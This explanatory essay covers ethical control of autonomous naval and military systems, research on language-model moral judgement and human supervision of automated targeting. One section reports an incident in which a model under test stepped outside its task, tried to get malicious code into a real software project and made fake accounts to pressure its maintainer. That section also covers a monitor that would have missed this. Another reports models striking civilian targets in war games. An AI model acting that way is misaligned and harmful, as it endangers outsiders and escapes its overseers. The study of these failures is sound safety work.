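On a mission that goes well, the drone would launch, fly to the sailor, keep watch until the rescuers have finished, go to the recovery point and wait for the crew to collect it (phases 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6). If the sailor had drifted away, it would search before keeping watch.

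Suppose instead that a rescue helicopter arrives during phase 4 and the drone can't keep watching the sailor without getting in the way. The phase ends in an exception, and the drone goes to phase 8. The planners still have to define "halt" carefully, because a drone that hovered in place might stay in the helicopter's path. The ship is close enough for an operator to take over, which is one reason Brutzman and colleagues class this as the basic mission.

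In the second mission, a vehicle looks for a drifting lifeboat beyond the horizon. It may lose contact with its commander there, so its orders need more default actions. It reports the lifeboat's position, marks it with a beacon and stays nearby until another vessel takes over or new orders arrive. If fuel runs low, it tries to remain with the people by landing on the lifeboat, attaching to it or drifting alongside.

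The third mission adds weapons. Pirates in small boats are trying to seize a merchant ship, and an armed vehicle follows the ship from beyond the range of small arms. The vehicle then moves closer to photograph every nearby boat. A person must confirm which boats are hostile before anyone can authorise lethal force. The vehicle tells the merchant crew what is about to happen and warns the pirates by loudspeaker, lights, siren, smoke and radio. If they don't retreat, the commander can order more warnings, a warning shot or an attack that starts with the closest threats. People can interrupt the attack. The planners leave open whether a vehicle that runs low on ammunition should keep fighting or save some.

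### The hospital ship decoy

In the fourth mission, which is about deception, robots are guarding a naval force in port near a hospital ship, which the law protects from attack. Enemy agents secretly board the hospital ship and attach devices that imitate a warship's electronic signals. The agents then retreat to safety, switch the devices on and wait for the robots to attack a ship on their own side.

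Brutzman and McGhee compare two sets of orders:

| Stage | Automatic response | Response with human confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | People set a threshold for threat signals and activate the robots | The same |
| Detection | Signals exceed the threshold, and the robots move towards them | The same |
| Identification | None | The robots check whether the source is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown |
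| Decision | The robots attack at once | The robots ask a person, who refuses permission to attack |
| Result | The robots damage or sink the hospital ship | The ship is safe, all forces go on alert, and the robots search for the intruders |

If the robots find the intruders, they still need authorisation to attack them.

The automatic orders contain no contradiction, and the robots follow them exactly, so a consistency check would not reveal the problem. Brutzman and colleagues call the resulting attack a war crime. Whether it legally was one would depend on what the people responsible knew and intended, since an honest mistake is not usually a war crime. But orders to attack the source of any strong enough signal would be hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target.

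The group also uses the decoy to argue that ethical control makes a navy fight better. The second set of orders defends the force better because it sends the robots after the real attackers. But the enemy's plan in this example depends on a hasty response, and other deceptions exploit hesitation. In 2000, al-Qaeda attackers used a disguised small boat full of explosives to bomb the American destroyer USS *Cole* in Yemen. Brutzman and colleagues write that the rules of engagement hindered the crew's response. Waiting for confirmation protects a harmless ship that looks hostile, but it can also give a disguised attacker time to kill people.

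The comparison changes both identification and human confirmation, so it can't show how much protection each provides. The person's decision is also unusually easy, because a navy should know where its own hospital ship is. If the encounter happened on the open sea and the person had only the robots' report, they might approve the attack, much as the captain of the *Vincennes* fired on the airliner.

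### Four levels of qualification

Navies test sailors before they give them dangerous jobs, and Brutzman and colleagues propose doing the same for machines. Their four levels match the four missions:

| Level | What the machine may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic | Save lives in close coordination with the commander | Sailor overboard |
| 2. Intermediate | Save lives far from the commander | Search and rescue |
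| 3. Advanced | Save lives or use lethal force over long periods, with restraint throughout | Countering pirates |
| 4. Operational standard | Save lives or use lethal force where an enemy interferes or deceives | Protecting a force |

At level 4, a person must confirm what the machine has identified and authorise any lethal force. The tests would include attempts to provoke the machine into breaking its constraints. Each version of its hardware and software would have its own record, which is sensible because an update could invalidate earlier test results.

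The levels don't yet have pass marks, such as the share of decoys a machine must recognise. Their order is also questionable, since a machine could qualify to use lethal force at level 3 without any test of how it handles deception. Pirates can deceive too, for instance by flying a fishing boat's flag or putting hostages on deck. Requiring the deception tests for every armed machine would be safer.

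### Orders that are clear, consistent and wrong

Most of the evidence for this approach comes from simulations. Aries completed real missions at sea, which supports the use of a finite set of phases, but its software had no ethical constraints. In 2020 Brutzman and colleagues still recommended field experiments and said all the missions needed full demonstrations.

Even thorough trials would not guarantee good orders. An order to sink every small boat within two kilometres of a merchant ship is clear and consistent, and a machine could follow it, but it could kill people who are out fishing. The software can check that a rule protecting fishing boats doesn't conflict with the other rules, but a person has to think of the rule. This follows from the group's principle that people, not algorithms, are responsible. Written limits have the advantage that a commander can read them before approving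 them, which is impossible with the numbers inside a learned controller. But a commander could still approve orders without fully understanding them, and the pirate mission alone takes three crowded diagrams.

The machine can also respond to events that nobody foresaw only by stopping or asking for help. Suppose a vehicle is tracking a lifeboat and comes across a second one that is sinking. A coastguard crew would probably go to the second boat. The vehicle's orders have no phase for this, so it can ask for new ones. If it has lost contact, it can only carry on or halt, and neither helps the people in the second boat.

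The group's comparison with "mission command", the military practice in which commanders explain the purpose of an operation and let subordinates use their initiative, is therefore too generous. A machine that follows a fixed set of phases can't depart from them to serve the purpose better. It is more like a subordinate with very detailed instructions, which may be what a commander wants from an armed robot.

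The approach also depends on recognising facts correctly. Brutzman and colleagues reject machine learning for applying the laws of war but accept that it can help to identify ships. If a classifier labels a fishing boat as a pirate boat, the machine could send its commander the wrong question.

### Whether unmanned vessels should rescue people

An order to help survivors is useless if the vessel can't do anything for them. Article 18 of the Second Geneva Convention requires the parties to a conflict to take "all possible measures" after each engagement to search for and collect the shipwrecked, wounded and sick. In *Naval robots and rescue*, Sparrow, McLaughlin and Howard (2017) point out that if the only vessels nearby are unmanned and have no rescue equipment, there may be no possible measures to take. They argue that designers should give these vessels some ability to help.

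The duty of rescue has several justifications. Anyone who goes to sea in wartime may need rescue, so all of them benefit from the duty, and leaving enemy sailors to drown does little to win a war. Rescue also gives people in the water some hope and can spare their families from never knowing what happened to them. It acknowledges that enemies who can no longer fight are simply people in need.

One objection is that nobody expects a torpedo or a mine to rescue anyone. Sparrow and colleagues reply that those weapons destroy themselves when they attack, while many unmanned vessels will still be there afterwards. Another objection is that robots are tools and only people have duties. But people need suitable tools to carry out their duties, so a duty to rescue can be a reason to put rescue equipment on the vessel. Otherwise a navy could reduce its legal duties by buying vessels that can't help.

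Cost and secrecy are more serious problems. Rescue equipment can make a vessel larger, slower and more expensive, and a submarine that helps survivors may reveal its position. In 1942, after an Allied attack on a German submarine that was rescuing survivors, Admiral Karl Dönitz ordered the fleet to stop such rescues. At the Nuremberg trials, Germany argued that a submarine's security came before rescue. That argument is weaker for an unmanned submarine because it has no crew to lose, although losing it could still endanger forces that depend on it.

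Sparrow and colleagues describe three kinds of help:

- A vessel could detect people who may need rescue and report their position to other ships, including enemy or neutral ones.
- It could release life rafts or flotation devices, and an unmanned submarine might be able to do this without surfacing.
- A very large vessel could take people aboard, but it would need protection against sabotage and some way to provide medical care.

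They conclude that unmanned vessels above a certain size should have at least some of these abilities. The first two are reasonable requirements for most large vessels. They considered the third beyond the technology of 2017, and medical care is still difficult to provide on a ship without a crew.

EMILY, a small remote-controlled rescue buoy that can support up to five people in the water, has already shown that unmanned vessels can help. It went to Greece in January 2016 and, according to Crisis Response Journal's *SAR Blog Look*, helped save more than two dozen lives. A person steered it, so its use there is evidence about the equipment, not about autonomous rescue.

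The pirate mission could benefit from the same kind of help. Its orders cover attacking the boats and preparing for the vehicle's recovery, but they include no phase for people thrown into the water. Article 18 applies to armed conflict and not to ordinary piracy, but there is a duty to rescue people at sea in peacetime too. After the attack, the planners could add a phase in which the vehicle searches for survivors, releases a raft and reports the survivors' position. Much of this phase could come from the lifeboat mission.

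## Moral judgement learned by language models

An unmanned vehicle that follows fixed phases has no instructions for a second lifeboat that is sinking. A language model could read a broad instruction such as "help people in danger at sea" and conclude that it should help the sinking boat first, even if nobody had foreseen the case. Models acquire this ability in training rather than from rules that developers write, and researchers disagree about how far people should rely on it.

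### From text to written principles

Zhu and Lazar (2026) recall in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that, until recently, most researchers expected a machine with moral understanding to need a moral theory written in code, a record of people's choices to learn from, or some undiscovered equivalent of human moral learning. Ordinary language-model training turned out to produce much of this understanding without any of these.

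A language model first learns by repeatedly predicting the next word in a huge collection of writing, while a training program adjusts it to predict better. People's writing is full of praise, blame, excuses and arguments about what someone should have done, so the model has to learn patterns in how people use these to predict the writing well.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, recorded the internal activity of 14 models on short descriptions of different kinds of wrongdoing, such as cruelty, unfairness and disloyalty. Models that had only learned to predict text already separated these kinds in a way that matched human labels, and later training changed this structure selectively. When the researchers artificially strengthened the activity linked to one kind, the models' moral answers shifted in the expected direction. This is evidence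 that the models had learned something more organised than memorised phrases. But a model can represent cruelty accurately without avoiding it. If it has only learned to predict text, it will continue a cruel person's speech as readily as a kind person's.

Developers therefore add feedback. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and a second program learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices. In the usual version, if one answer scores *d* points more than another, the predicted chance that people prefer it is

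1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

so a lead of 2 points means about 88 per cent. The developers then train the model to produce answers that score well. Wallach's old objection to learning systems, that nobody knows quite what goal to set, still applies, because the goal here is approval. An answer that people like is usually a decent one, but it may only sound decent.

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect. In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described a method called Constitutional AI, which replaces many of them with feedback from a model. The developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, in ordinary language. The model drafts an answer, criticises it against one of the principles and rewrites it. The developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares further pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices produce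 the scores.

Written principles reduce the need to list every rule. The rule against a rescue boat moving off while someone was holding on to its side needed one exception after another, including one for leaking life jackets. With a language model, the designer could write "do not endanger people in the water", and the model could apply this to a leaking life jacket because it has read many descriptions of what life jackets are for. However, nobody can tell from the sentence how the model will interpret it. A commander can check every path through a short mission order, but finding out how a model will apply "endanger" requires testing it on many cases.

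### Constitutions for robots

Google DeepMind's *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes constitutions for robots and a set of test questions, the ASIMOV Benchmark, which the researchers built partly from hospital injury reports. Many of the questions combine a picture of a scene, a written description of the context and an instruction. The model has to judge whether the instruction is desirable, with or without a constitution to guide it, and the researchers compare its judgements with people's.

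The researchers also had software draft constitutions and amend them automatically, adding qualifications to rules that were too blunt. They were interested in how specific a rule should be. "Never hand anyone a knife" is easy to apply, but it would stop a kitchen robot from helping a cook. "Do not injure anyone" covers far more situations, but the robot has to work out which ones. Isaac Asimov's First Law is broader still, since it also forbids a robot to let a person come to harm through inaction. A robot that took this literally might never finish its chores because it would keep leaving them to prevent harm elsewhere.

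With the best generated constitution, the model's verdicts matched people's 84.3 per cent of the time, more often than with no constitution or with one written by people. Because the benchmark shows the model the scene, the model has a better chance of noticing the child's hand beside the knife than the robot arm's governor, which was given only a description of its task. But judging the instruction once is not enough, because the child may walk in ten seconds later. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2025 test on first-person video in which the best models of the time understood physical and social norms far less well than people did.

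### Advice that people rated above a philosopher's

The best-known evidence in favour of language models is *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025). In the first of its studies, people rated a GPT model's explanations of moral judgements as slightly more correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than those of ordinary participants. The second study compared a model with an expert. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from the New York Times column "The Ethicist", written either by OpenAI's GPT-4o or by the column's author, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They rated the model's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, with no significant difference in nuance.

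This is good evidence that people would accept moral advice from a model, but weaker evidence that the advice was right, because the study measured what online raters thought of it and the training had already selected for answers that people like. The same doubt applies to the Moral Machine survey. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such findings should be treated with caution, given how difficult the column's questions are.

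Zhu and Lazar avoid opinion ratings by using a benchmark called MoReBench. It consists of 1,000 dilemmas, each with a marking scheme, or rubric, written by professional philosophers. A rubric lists the points that a good analysis of the case should cover. When models wrote free-form answers, they covered only about 60 to 75 per cent of what the rubrics required, and the benchmark's developers concluded that the models were limited. Zhu and Lazar object that the philosophers and the models had different tasks. The philosophers listed everything relevant, while the models wrote an essay, and a good essay leaves things out. So they asked models to write rubrics as well, for 100 of the cases:

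| Model | Share of the human rubric captured by the model's rubric | Score of the model's free-form answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The models can clearly identify which considerations matter. In 100 cases chosen to favour the philosophers, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 considerations found only in the models' rubrics and 2,542 found only in the philosophers'.

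The lower half of the table makes the result less impressive. The last four models are small and old, yet two of them captured more of the philosopher's points than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. If a model small enough to run on a phone can list four-fifths of what a philosopher lists, then listing considerations is easy and barely separates strong models from weak ones. The free-form scores do separate them, and writing an answer is closer to what a medic or a commander has to do, which is to decide which considerations matter most in the case at hand. The scoring of the lists also has two limitations. A model that listed more points would be more likely to include the philosopher's, and a language model judged whether two points matched.

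Zhu and Lazar also challenge the free-form scores. They found that 44 per cent of the human rubrics broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting these rubrics to fit the rule raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average, so some of the models' apparent weakness came from the marking.

Almost all of this research has another limitation. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticise researchers for relying on prepackaged scenarios that highlight the morally relevant features, and for seldom checking whether a model recognises that it needs more information. A dilemma about the drone at the hospital would normally state that the six people are guards, or that nobody knows who they are. The real drone gets a picture of people with rifles and has to recognise that it needs to know who they are.

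### Answers that change with the wording

People's moral judgements are affected by things that should not matter, and language models inherit some of these weaknesses and add new ones. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared several models with people in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. In the first study, a representative sample of 285 Americans and the models responded to 22 dilemmas (the design is described in an earlier version of the paper, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*). When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. When saving more people meant breaking a moral rule, the models usually favoured doing nothing, and they showed this omission bias more strongly than people did.

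A second study, with 490 people, replicated the omission bias and found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", whichever action that implied, a bias people did not share. For example, such a model might answer "no" when asked whether a rescue boat should leave its patrol route to investigate a faint shout, and "no" again when asked whether it should stay on the route, which gives the boat no usable guidance. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that both biases also appeared in more natural cases.

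A model that leans towards inaction might be acceptable as a check on a drone's attacks, where inaction is mostly safe, but a poor choice for deciding whom the boat should rescue, where inaction can be deadly.

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models gave different moral judgements when the options were called "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier findings about which moral preferences models share with people do not hold. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases.

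In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's moral choices fit a consistent ranking, which is a more basic question than whether its values are good. If a model weighs wrongs against each other and judges A worse than B, and B worse than C, it should also judge A worse than C. Their example is a choice among three military targets of equal value. Attacking the first would make civilians watch soldiers die, attacking the second would damage an ally's tanks, and attacking the third would destroy an important religious site. A model that ranked these in a circle could still write an eloquent defence of every choice, but it could not have been picking the least bad target, because a circular ranking has no least bad option.

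The researchers gave five models pairs of short descriptions, each showing a violation of one of seven moral principles, and asked which was worse. They used six levels of severity and presented every pair in both orders, which made 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking matched the option the model leaned towards in every pair. Only 8 sets passed a stricter test, in which the model had to favour that option with at least 90 per cent probability every time. GPT-5.2 did best, passing the weaker test in 10 of its 12 sets and the stricter one in 6.

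The models' choices were far more consistent than chance would produce, although Wasson and colleagues present this as a poor result. Seven principles make 21 pairs, so there are 2,097,152 possible patterns of choices, and only 5,040 of them fit a ranking. A model that chose at random would pass the weaker test about once in 400 sets. The models showed this consistency even though the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning and took each choice from the first word of the answer. The study therefore measures snap judgements, which may differ from what the same models would conclude after working through a case.

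The effect of presentation order is harder to excuse. People show order effects too, but nobody would accept the order in which options were mentioned as a moral reason for choosing one. In 26 of 30 comparisons, swapping which option came first changed the ranking or the way in which the choices failed to form one. Some of these changes may have been small, since two principles trading places would be enough to count, but others were large. In one set, Grok ranked physical cruelty as the worst of the seven wrongs, but ranked it second from the bottom when the order of the options was reversed.

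Averaging hid these inconsistencies. When the researchers pooled each model's answers, four of the five models produced a clear ranking, with physical cruelty as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad, much as people's rankings do. But for three of those four, the pooled ranking matched none of the individual sets. A robot makes one decision at a time, so a developer who reports only average agreement with human values leaves out what a buyer most needs to know, which is how reliable the individual decisions are. A practical safeguard is to put each question to the model in both orders and treat a changed answer as "don't know", which could send the case to a person or trigger a cautious default.

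### Performance and competence

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas et al., 2026) distinguishes moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model that sends the boat to the right swimmer because the prompt mentioned that swimmer first has performed well without showing moral competence, and it will choose wrongly when the prompt mentions another swimmer first.

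This resembles Moor's contrast between acting according to ethics and acting from it, but it does not require consciousness. Competence in this sense matters because nobody can test a model on every case it will handle. If its answers depend on the right considerations, there is some reason to expect good answers in untested cases. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the co-authors works, gives the example of a model that allocates organ transplants, and quotes the paper's claim that proof of competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale".

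One way to test a model for moral competence is to change a single detail of a case and see whether its recommendation changes. It should change if the armed people beside the hospital turn out to be its guards, but not if the hospital is painted blue instead of white. The omission bias, the lean towards "no" and the order effects are all cases where the answer changes with a detail that should not matter. Yu and colleagues found that internal representations of moral concepts do influence a model's answers, which is some evidence of competence.

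The reasons a model gives are a less reliable guide. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 answers from 13 models to six classic dilemmas, including one about a man who could steal a drug to save his dying wife. Another model sorted the answers by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86 per cent of the models' answers, against roughly 20 per cent of people's. For most models, the stated reasons and the choices broadly matched. A few, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave reasons typical of the highest stages but made choices that the researchers associated with lower ones. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism" and suspect that training rewards talk of rights and dignity whether or not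 the model has absorbed the principles.

That suspicion is reasonable, but the mismatch is hard to interpret. Kohlberg classified people by their reasons because a principled person might steal the drug or refuse to, so a choice alone doesn't show someone's stage. It is also odd to fault a model for arguing from principle about every dilemma, since many philosophers do the same. The best check on a model's reasons is what it does when it has a task to finish.

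### Ninety simulated conflicts

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* had three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, act as countries at war in 90 multi-turn simulated crises set in three regions. All three attacked civilian objects in breach of the rule of distinction, at rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The models also accepted more civilian harm as the crises went on. Their average on the study's scale rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

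*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* tested ordinary public models without military adaptation, and it does not claim that every situation had one right answer. It compared the models only with each other, so its figures do not show whether human officers would have hit fewer civilian targets in the same game. The rise over time is still worrying, because a test that used each question only once, at the start of a crisis, would have missed it.

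GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.1 date from 2024, so their breach rates are weak evidence about the models that an armed force would choose today. The more lasting finding is that the three models differed so much. An army that replaced one model with another could multiply its strikes on civilian objects under the same rules of engagement. A buyer also cannot assume that a newer model will be more restrained, so anyone who proposes a current model for such work should first test it in the same kind of simulation.

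### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately left internet access on and that the usual safeguards against misuse were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), this caused no real-world harm.

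The model had described the maintainer as a simulated character. If it sincerely believed this, its mistake would be a recognition error, like mistaking a sickle for a rifle. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident with a simulated internet. They took the model's summary of its own work from just before the attack and added statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it directly about the attack.

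With about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. With 16, it still attacked in every run, so the evidence had changed its answers without changing what it did. Only adding a section with an instruction not to attack greatly reduced the attacks, to 3 of 25 runs.

Five of the other six models in the comparison, including models from OpenAI, also often went ahead with an attack that they called harmful when asked, while Claude Opus 5.5 did not. The size of this gap between what models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch in just three models. In the runs where models attacked, 11 to 57 per cent of the reasoning records, depending on the model, mentioned possible harm to real people.

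Järviniemi and colleagues describe the fault in Mythos 5 as "motivated reasoning". For example, the model noticed that the software project contained a file of instructions for an AI assistant and concluded that the maintainer must be an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the task to continue. The captain of the *Vincennes* made a similar error when he fitted each new signal to an early guess. Arkin expected that robots could avoid this weakness because they feel no stress. Mythos 5 was under no stress, but the researchers suspect that training that rewards finishing tasks produced a similar effect. They did not have enough information about its training to confirm this.

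The institute also ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios with a similar temptation:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

A low attack rate does not always mean restraint. When GPT-5.5 stopped short of attacking, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. The newer Claude models mostly gave the better reason, that the attack was harmful or outside the task. But they also recognised far more often that somebody was testing their ethics, and the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from this awareness. GPT-6 Astra has the opposite complication. It stated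 in 89 per cent of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, and it might behave differently if it believed them.

All of this evidence comes from hacking exercises, and a model that cheats in one may not be reckless when controlling a rescue boat. People's stated attitudes are also a weak guide to their conduct, as the Army's 2008 report on soldiers in Iraq acknowledged. Still, the result undermines the common practice of questioning a model about dilemmas and deploying it if its answers are good. Mythos 5 could have given good answers about the same attack it was carrying out. A useful test has to give the model a long, difficult task that it can finish sooner by harming someone.

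Since many of these models judged the attack correctly when asked, a designer could let one model act and ask a separate one only whether each serious step would harm anyone outside the task. The second model would serve as an ethical governor that can interpret broad principles. It would need the raw facts, not just the first model's account of them, because a plausible excuse can deceive a checker. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitoring software would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did, since the model's own reasoning made it look acceptable.

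## Human supervision while the system operates

A plausible excuse can fool both a human supervisor and a checking program. A supervisor makes a machine safer only if they can find out what is really happening and have the time and means to act on it. How much of this is possible depends on the supervisor's job.

### Approving, watching and setting the task

Armies and engineers distinguish three arrangements. With a "human in the loop", the machine proposes each action and waits for a person to approve it. With a "human on the loop", the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a "human out of the loop", a person sets the task and the machine carries it out alone. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, matches the first two to the Pentagon's categories of "semi-autonomous" weapons, which attack only targets a person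 has selected, and "operator-supervised" weapons, which let a person intervene.

| The person's job | What they must know | Time they have | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Whether this action is right, and what the machine may have missed | As long as the machine can wait | The machine does nothing |
| Watch and stop it | What the machine is about to do, and what a mistake would look like | From the moment it signals its intention until it acts | It carries on unwatched, unless designers make it stop |
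| Set the task | How it chooses targets, where it will go and what could change there | Hours or days beforehand, none afterwards | Nothing changes, and nobody can recall it |

Suppose the drone at the hospital needs a person's approval for each attack. That person has to find out whether the six people are guards, whether anyone has warned the hospital, and who is inside. This may take several phone calls, but the drone can circle in the meantime. If the enemy jams the link, the drone holds fire. A rescue boat that needed approval for each rescue would also do nothing if it lost its link, and the swimmer would drown.

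A person who only watches a drone and steps in when it errs may have too little time to stop an attack. If the supervisor takes eight seconds to notice that the drone has picked the wrong target and two to press the button, and the signal takes one more to arrive, a drone that fires five seconds after displaying its target has already fired. The drone also can't distinguish a supervisor who is silent because he approves from one whose radio is dead. Designers can fix this by having the control station send a regular signal and making the drone hold fire whenever the signal stops. But an enemy could then disarm the whole fleet by jamming the signal, which is one reason armies want machines that need no link.

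In the third arrangement, people supervise the machine only through orders fixed before launch. This suits a submarine better than a drone over a town, where pupils might leave school an hour after launch.

### Two aircraft shot down in 2003

The US Army's Patriot air defence system can work in either of the first two ways. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it shot down two friendly aircraft, one in each mode.

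On 23 March, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. Its flight path fitted the system's broad criteria for such missiles, and its identification equipment did not respond. The Patriot crew, who had been trained to trust the system, had about a minute to decide and approved the shot.

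On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, explains in *Army of None* (2018) that a headquarters officer ordered the launchers made ready but never ordered anyone to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles in about 30 days, during which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Patriot's designers had prepared it for heavy missile attacks, but nearly everything in the sky over Iraq was friendly, which is another example of the problem of rare targets. A person was already in the loop when Patriot shot down the Tornado. The board wanted operators to have more involvement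 and control, but this would have helped only if they also had better information.

### Meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control. The first, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts those reasons depend on. The second, tracing, is that its actions can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

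The Tornado case fails the first condition. The commanders had an overwhelming reason not to shoot at their own side, but the Patriot responded to a flight path and a missing identification reply. It would have recommended firing whether the target was an enemy missile or a friendly jet with a broken transponder.

The tracing condition is harder to judge. The battery's crew approved the shot but didn't know how easily the system could mistake a jet for a missile. The system's engineers presumably knew more about its criteria, but they didn't choose to use them in a sky full of friendly aircraft. On a strict reading, nobody satisfied the condition, even though it is clear who approved the launch.

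So a person's approval is not sufficient for meaningful human control. By the same account, it isn't always necessary, since an unmanned vehicle that stays with a lifeboat after losing contact may be responding to exactly the reasons its commander had for sending it. The account's two conditions are less useful to someone deciding whether to accept a particular weapon. They don't specify how many relevant reasons a system must respond to, how much a supervisor must understand, or whose reasons count when a commander and a lawyer disagree.

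### Why people approve wrong recommendations

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine recommends, or to overlook what it fails to flag, despite evidence to the contrary. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students monitored the instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students who had it responded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid gave a recommendation that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

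Those participants were students, but expertise only partly protects people from following wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group was right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced group was right 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong.

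Suppose those last two rates applied to an officer reviewing 100 proposed attacks, of which 90 are on combatants and 10 on civilians. The officer would stop about 5 of the 10 wrongful attacks and also about 16 of the lawful ones. The officer would be right about 78 times in 100, compared with 90 for the machine alone. The review may still be worthwhile, because killing a civilian is much worse than sparing a combatant. But the other 5 wrongful attacks would go ahead with an officer's approval, which might make them look more carefully considered than they were.

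Some familiarity with AI may even make supervision worse. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft as friendly or hostile with different kinds of help. People with the least knowledge of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little more knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course might therefore lead a supervisor to rely too much on the system.

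### Twenty seconds per target

The most serious allegations of nominal supervision concern Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on an Israeli system called Lavender, drawing on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system rated how likely people were to belong to an armed group and had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects. They also said that early in the war, officers accepted its output knowing that it was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was male.

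The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and in its own stricter directives.

These statements are partly compatible, because the military described what analysts must do and the officers described what they did. Officers under pressure could have skipped a sound written procedure. The officers' account is detailed and comes from several people, but outsiders can't check the records, so the 20-second figure is testimony and not a measured average. Lavender did not fire weapons itself. If the officers' account is right, people approved every strike but had very little control, even though this arrangement is supposed to give them the most.

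Review time limits how much one person can supervise. If a supervisor works 50 minutes of each hour and a proper review takes *t* minutes, they can examine 50 / *t* alerts an hour. Ten minutes is a modest allowance for reading the intelligence, studying the images, checking who else is nearby and recording a reason, and it limits the supervisor to five alerts an hour.

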